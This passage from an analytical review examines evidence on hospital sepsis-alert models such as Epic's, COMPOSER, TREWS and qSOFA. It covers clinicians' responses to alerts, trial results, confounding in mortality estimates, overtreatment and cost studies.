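(The PPV for TREWS is the share of flagged patients who had sepsis by the later label.)

Epic's model had the lowest PPV and got the fewest responses, as one would expect if accuracy matters. But the other three models also had their developers on site. University or hospital teams built them for their own colleagues and promoted them, whereas Epic's model came from a vendor. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of local support. The response rates also aren't directly comparable, because some count acknowledgments and others count evaluations or answers.

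COMPOSER is a partial counterexample. In the earlier test, v1 had a higher PPV than COMPOSER in the emergency department, but nurses answered nearly all of COMPOSER's alerts once it went live. They got fewer than two alerts each a month, and this low number may have mattered more than the share that were correct.

Staff at the Mayo Clinic kept responding to alerts after specificity fell from 96% to 80%, but the alerts may still have been fairly good. If the tool caught 80% of cases and 10% of patients had sepsis, the fall in specificity would have reduced the PPV from about 69% to 31%, which is still higher than ESM v2's PPV at any of the four health systems. The result suggests that clinicians tolerate a large loss of accuracy from a high starting point, but it doesn't show that they would tolerate any level of accuracy.

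Moderate differences in accuracy might also have little effect on behavior because each nurse sees too few alerts to notice them. A nurse who gets 1.65 alerts a month, as in San Diego, sees about ten in six months. The chance that none of those ten patients has sepsis is 11% if the model's PPV is 20%, and 35% if it is 10%. The nurse could easily have the same experience with either model, so personal experience is a poor guide to which is better. Colleagues' opinions and how the model was launched are likely to shape the nurse's view instead.

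Staff do notice very poor precision quickly when alerts are frequent. The health system with the 13% acknowledgment rate appears to have had about 460 alerts a day, and it later replaced Epic's score with another company's. At the University of Michigan, nurses' complaints during the pandemic led the hospital to switch off v1's alerts. In both places, the decision eventually changed because clinicians rejected the model, so accuracy may influence purchases, but slowly and through the staff.

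Nearly all this evidence comes from models that hospitals had already chosen to deploy. If hospitals reject the least accurate models before deployment, the rest will be similar in accuracy, and accuracy will seem to matter less than it does. Two-thirds of the post-deployment studies that van der Vegt and colleagues reviewed did not report the model's accuracy in use, so few can be used to compare accuracy with how clinicians responded.

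The four health systems in the 2026 study could provide a much better test. Each replaced v1 with the more accurate v2 but kept the same vendor, record system and most of its staff. If those hospitals logged who responded to the alerts, they could compare response rates before and after the switch, adjusting for any change in the number of alerts.

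## Do patients do better when hospitals use these models?

Two randomized trials of learned models have shown that sepsis alerts can get patients treated sooner. It is much less certain that the alerts save lives. The largest trial to count deaths tested qSOFA, a score a nurse can work out by hand, while most of the evidence that learned models reduce sepsis deaths comes from non-randomized studies. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine studies of AI tools in live use, four of them on sepsis. They rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for treatment speed and similar measures, and low for outcomes such as death.

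### SCREEN, a large trial of a simple score

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the SCREEN trial, which ran on 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. Software calculated qSOFA from patients' records and raised an alert when a patient met two of its three criteria. At first the alerts were hidden from staff on every ward. About every two months, the researchers made them visible on five more wards, chosen in random order, until all 45 had them. According to the protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and a nurse and a physician both had to acknowledge it. According to NEJM Journal Watch, ward staff also received training, so the trial tested the alert and the training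 together.

Within 12 hours of an alert, doctors ordered intravenous fluids for 14.4% of flagged patients on wards where staff could see the alerts, compared with 6.8% on wards where they could not. After statistical adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

However, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, a summary by Critical Care Reviews, gives almost the same raw death rates with visible alerts (3.2%) and without them (3.1%), so the 15% difference comes entirely from the adjustment.

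The results of a trial like this need adjustment, because most patients without visible alerts come from its early months and most patients with them from its later months. The pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients between those periods. COVID-19 was present at admission in 11.8% of patients with visible alerts and 5.2% of those without. If, hypothetically, alerts cut deaths by 15% but patients were sicker in the second half of the trial, the raw death rates could show no benefit.

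| | Deaths without alerts | Deaths with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the trial | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Second half of the trial | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Everyone, if 80% of those without alerts came in the first half and 80% of those with alerts in the second | 3.2% | 3.2% |

SCREEN's result is possible, but it depends on how well the researchers' model estimated the death rate the later patients would have had without alerts. That rate could not be observed, and it would have to be about 3.7% to give a 15% reduction.

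The trial also found some harms.

| Outcome | With visible alerts | Without | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| Emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
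| New *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |

(The ratios for deaths and blood pressure drugs compare risks, and the others compare odds, which are nearly the same for rare events.)

If these ratios reflect the alerts' true effects, the alerts prevented about 140 deaths, but they also led to about 215 more patients starting kidney treatment and about 40 more catching *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. Some of the extra kidney treatment may have gone to very ill people whom the alerts kept alive, and some may reflect COVID-19, which can damage the kidneys. But the pandemic can't easily explain both the fewer deaths and the added harms. If the researchers adjusted too little for the sicker patients in later months, the harms look too large and the benefit too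 small; adjusting too much would do the opposite.

### Randomized trials of learned models

The main randomized evidence on Epic's model comes from a trial of v1 that Tarabichi and colleagues reported in 2022, with 598 sepsis patients in one US emergency department. For roughly half of them, the doctor saw an unobtrusive flag in the record and a pharmacist got an automatic message. Taj and colleagues report that these patients got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. The 42-minute difference suggests that this trial is the basis for Epic's statement that hospitals using v1 gave antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner.

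The patients with alerts also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for those without. That measure combines survival with length of stay, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer deaths.

v1 was poor at recognizing sepsis before doctors did, but even a late alert can speed up treatment. The trial had no group with only the flag or only the pharmacist, so nobody knows how much the model contributed.

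A 2024 Thai trial comes closer to testing whether a better model makes a difference, because both groups had an alert. Kijpaisalratana and colleagues randomized shifts in a large hospital's emergency department to either a machine-learning model, with alerts on a shared screen, or a conventional alert with fixed rules. Among 574 patients with sepsis, 68.4% got antibiotics within an hour with the machine-learning model and 60.1% with the fixed rules. The median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter with the model (46 minutes versus 50), because the department was already fast. Taj and colleagues have some concerns about bias, because staff knew which alert they had and the groups were unequal in size (256 and 318).

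Earlier trials had mixed results. Boussina and colleagues describe one by Shimabukuro and colleagues that found fewer deaths and shorter stays with a machine-learning model. That trial had only 142 patients, so a few deaths could have changed the result. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, lists a trial by Scott and colleagues that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

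Researchers have run large trials to test whether learned models reduce mortality, but those models predict deterioration in general rather than sepsis specifically. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial of one model, which uses nurses' notes and charting, in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the model and 0.95% in the others. That relative difference is very large for a warning score, and with only 74 units, some of it may come from differences between the patients in the two groups.

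*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, June 2026) describes a trial that used AI after treatment instead of before it. The trial randomized 66 emergency physicians in San Diego. A language model checked whether their patients' care had met the SEP-1 quality measure, and half of the physicians received feedback soon afterward. Compliance was 82.9% with feedback and 70.1% without. Most of the gain came from the rule on intravenous fluids, which hospitals can partly satisfy through better documentation. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, but with only 301 patients, the trial could not have detected a modest effect.

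### Why a mortality trial is hard to run

If a model reduced mortality among septic patients from 10% to 9%, a trial would need about 27,000 septic patients, by the standard sample-size formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two San Diego emergency departments that use COMPOSER treat about 2,900 septic patients a year, so a trial there would take more than nine years. Twenty departments of that size could finish in slightly under a year, although randomizing whole departments instead of individual patients would raise the number of patients needed.

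Few university teams can organize that. A company that supplies a model to hundreds of hospitals could do it much more easily, because a hospital that already plans to turn on the alerts can randomize the order in which its wards get them. The SCREEN trial randomized its wards this way.

So far, the best evidence that these tools reduce deaths is for qSOFA, one of the least accurate, which misses two-thirds of patients with severe sepsis. If qSOFA really prevents 15% of deaths on a ward, a reasonable inference is that a more accurate model with the same response should do at least as well. However, the Thai trial, which compared a learned alert with a rule-based one, found only a small gain in speed. SCREEN's result might equally mean that the response to an alert matters more than the score that triggers it.

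### Fewer deaths without randomization

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 septic patients at five hospitals whom TREWS had flagged before they got antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Taj and colleagues give the relative reduction as 18.7%, which implies mortality of about 14.3% instead of 17.6%.

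All these patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt confirmation with late or no confirmation, not hospitals with and without TREWS. An obvious alternative explanation for the difference in outcomes is that clinicians confirm the clearer cases sooner. A man who arrives at 10 a.m. with a fever and obvious pneumonia probably gets a quick confirmation, and his infection is easy to identify and treat. A woman with liver failure and no fever at 3 a.m. may not get one, and she might do worse even if a clinician confirmed the alert promptly.

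The researchers could adjust only for recorded differences. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts on younger patients, who tend to survive. Taj and colleagues rate the risk of bias as serious.

For COMPOSER, Boussina and colleagues compared the five months after the alerts went live with the previous 705 days.

| | Sepsis deaths in hospital |
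|---|---|
| Before COMPOSER | 10.3% |
| After COMPOSER | 9.5% |
| Predicted for the same months without COMPOSER | 11.4% (95% confidence interval 9.8–13.0) |

The reported benefit of 1.9 percentage points is the difference between the predicted and actual death rates in the table's last two rows. The death rate fell by only 0.8 points, and the other 1.1 points are an increase that the researchers' statistical model predicted but that did not happen. The prediction may be right, since it accounts for season, patient volume and existing illnesses, but the actual rate is only just below the prediction's margin of error.

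Care may also have improved for other reasons. The earlier period covered two years of the pandemic, and the team began preparing staff six months before the launch. The fall was statistically significant at the safety-net hospital but not at the specialist center. Every department in the system had the alerts, so none could serve as a comparison. An evaluation of a deterioration model by Verma and colleagues, discussed in the 2026 review of causal studies, shows why a comparison group matters. Mortality fell after the launch, but when the researchers compared that change with the trend in units without the model, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

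ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14% relative fall in mortality among patients flagged at hospitals there, also without randomization.

### When doctors count more mild cases

Cull and colleagues reported lower sepsis mortality after their trauma center introduced v1. The model's best accuracy result also came from this center. They identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, so a change in who gets the diagnosis could distort the before-and-after comparison.

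Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis in a year and 20 of them die. The next year, alerts prompt doctors to diagnose sepsis in 40 more patients with milder illness, two of whom die. Sepsis mortality falls from 20% to 15.7% (22 of 140), even if the alerts don't change who dies.

Such changes in diagnosis could be large. In *Beyond the Alert*, Biesack (2026) cites data showing that sepsis hospitalizations in Massachusetts more than tripled in a decade, and asks how much of the increase comes from changes in documentation.

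Boussina and colleagues used Sepsis-3 instead of codes, which helps, but Sepsis-3 still requires someone to order cultures and antibiotics. After COMPOSER went live, the San Diego departments recorded about 11% more sepsis cases per day. Some of the additional cases may have been mild. But the typical septic patient had the same lactate level and degree of organ dysfunction before and after, so mild cases probably explain only part of the fall in mortality. SCREEN avoids the problem because it counted deaths among all ward patients, whether or not anyone diagnosed sepsis.

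*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with sepsis alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Pooling studies does not remove a bias they share, so if most of them compared septic patients before and after an alert was launched, general improvements in care and the diagnosis of more mild cases could produce the same result.

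### Could faster antibiotics account for the fall in deaths?

Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour of delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. At that rate, treating patients 42 minutes sooner, as in Tarabichi's trial, would lower a death rate of 10% by about 0.3 percentage points, saving about one life for every 370 septic patients. That benefit would be worthwhile, but a trial of 598 patients could not detect it. At the same rate, the 17% reduction in deaths that Boussina and colleagues report would require giving antibiotics nearly five hours sooner on average.

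The published figures also allow a rough comparison between the deaths each alert is supposed to have prevented and the number of additional patients who got treatment. (The right-hand column follows from the differences in raw or expected percentages.)

| Study | Deaths prevented, by the study's estimate | Additional patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | About 140 | About 330 got fluids within 12 hours, and about 370 got new antibiotics |
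| COMPOSER | 22 | About 21 got antibiotics within the recommended time |

Even very effective treatment would not save almost every patient who got it. Alerts can help in ways that these counts leave out, such as by prompting a nurse to check a patient more often or helping a doctor find an abscess sooner. Patients were also more likely to get enough fluids when hospitals used COMPOSER. Still, the counts suggest that the true effect on deaths is smaller than either study's estimate.

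*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 Korean study, describes a general warning model that hospitals introduced at different times. Among 8,336 admissions with sepsis, the adjusted risk of death was 22% lower with the model. But among patients with alerts, doctors stepped up antibiotics only 2.6 hours sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

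Earlier antibiotics probably help some patients much more than others. Liu and colleagues (2017) studied 35,000 septic patients in California emergency departments. Each hour of delay was associated with a rise in mortality of 1.8 percentage points in septic shock, but only 0.3 points in sepsis without organ failure or shock. The study was observational, and patients treated late may also have had more confusing symptoms, so delay may not account for all of the extra deaths. Alam and colleagues (2018) had Dutch ambulance crews give antibiotics to randomly chosen patients with suspected sepsis, few of whom were in shock. Treatment started about an hour and a half earlier than with usual care, but 8% of patients died within 28 days in both groups.

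Patients in shock gain the most from fast treatment, but staff can usually see that they are very ill. An early-warning model is more likely to give staff new information about patients who don't look ill yet, but many of them can safely wait an hour for a test result.

### The risk of overtreatment

Most patients who trigger an alert don't have sepsis, so treatment that helps septic patients can still do harm overall. At COMPOSER's reported PPV of 20%, about 190 of its 235 alerts a month would have been for patients without sepsis. Boussina and colleagues did not study what happened to these patients, including whether they got antibiotics they didn't need.

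In SCREEN, 80.8% of flagged patients on wards with visible alerts got new antibiotics during their stay, compared with 72.2% on wards without them. *C. difficile* infections increased, as expected with more antibiotic use, but resistant bacteria unexpectedly became less common. The changing mix of patients during the pandemic may have affected both results. Epic, by contrast, has said that antibiotic use did not rise with v1.

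Besides the risks from antibiotics, a large volume of fluid can be dangerous for someone with heart failure. Kshatri (2026) argues in *From AUC to Action* that emergency departments should judge alerts by whether they change care safely, which includes checking for overtreatment as well as faster antibiotics. A study that follows only patients with sepsis would miss overtreatment of patients who don't have it.

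### How much depends on the response?

A July 2026 study in NEJM AI covered 11 New Jersey hospitals that linked the Epic Deterioration Index directly to their critical-care rapid response team. The index estimates a patient's risk of getting much worse for any reason, including sepsis, and updates every 15 minutes. When a patient scored above 60, the software automatically sent a message to the team's phones. It held back the message if the patient was already getting intensive or comfort care, or had triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

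RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, reports the results for 23,132 high-risk patients:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid response team called | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjusting for patients' risk, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill to begin with. The hospitals had also trained staff and added alerts to the record. Stephen O'Mahony, one of the researchers, said the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm". Comparing earlier and later patients can't separate the effect of the messages sent to the team from that of the training, or either of them from other improvements in care, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" the effect of pairing scores with messages.

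Older studies of general deterioration scores suggest that it matters who gets the alert.

| Study | Who got the alert | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues, 2013 | A nurse manager | No difference in deaths or intensive care transfers |
| Escobar and colleagues, 2020 | Nurses working remotely, who contacted the rapid response team | 16% lower risk of death within 30 days |
| New Jersey hospitals, 2026 | The rapid response team | 18% lower odds of death in hospital |

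*Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review, describes Bailey's alerts as highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, yet telling a nurse manager about the flagged patients changed nothing. The lack of a team to act on these accurate alerts could explain the result. But Bailey's study was also a randomized trial, with 19,116 patients, and the other two studies were not randomized, so its stronger design may be why it found no benefit.

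*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, by Gallo and colleagues, made a fairer comparison by using the alert threshold of the Epic Deterioration Index. On four general medical units, an alert brought nurses and physicians together to discuss the patient. Patients just above and just below the threshold are almost equally ill, but only those above it trigger the alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at that point is probably due to the alert and the discussion. The study found fewer emergencies just above the threshold. Those emergencies included calls to the rapid response team, which the New Jersey program was meant to increase, so a change in the number of calls doesn't show by itself whether patients are doing better.

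To separate the effect of the score from the effect of the response, researchers could randomize wards to one of three arrangements: the model alerts the bedside nurse, the model alerts the rapid response team, or the team visits any patient with a high score on a simple scale such as NEWS2. If patients did equally well under the last two, a hospital would do better to spend its money on the team than on a more accurate model.

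### Does it save money?

Few researchers have measured the costs of a sepsis model in real use. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, 2026) evaluates BIAlert-Sepsis at a 450-bed hospital in Palma, Spain. In 2019 the hospital replaced the rule-based alert it had used since 2011 with this learned model. The study compares 6,168 septic patients from before the change with 1,871 from after it, leaving out most of the pandemic.

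The average cost of an admission fell from €26,517 to €24,630, and the share of patients who needed intensive care fell from 34.4% to 30.4%. Sepsis made up 3.5% of admissions in both periods, so more diagnoses of mild cases probably don't explain these declines. General improvements in care are a more plausible explanation, because the earlier period began in 2011 and hospitals have since found many ways to shorten stays.

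Costs fell by 7% before adjustment, but the researchers estimated a fall of 26% to 31% after it. Adjustment roughly quadrupled the effect, which is a reason for caution, especially since the patients were similar in age, sex and organ dysfunction. The calculation included both the calendar year and the period when the model was in use, which largely overlap, so the result depends heavily on how costs would have changed without the model.

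Giglio and colleagues project a net benefit of €3.55 million over five years, a return of 528%. They calculated the savings from official daily rates and describe the result as an upper bound, because a bed that empties a day sooner still needs staff and usually goes to another patient. They included costs of €200,000 for installation and €100,000 a year for maintenance, but not the time nurses and doctors spend answering alerts.
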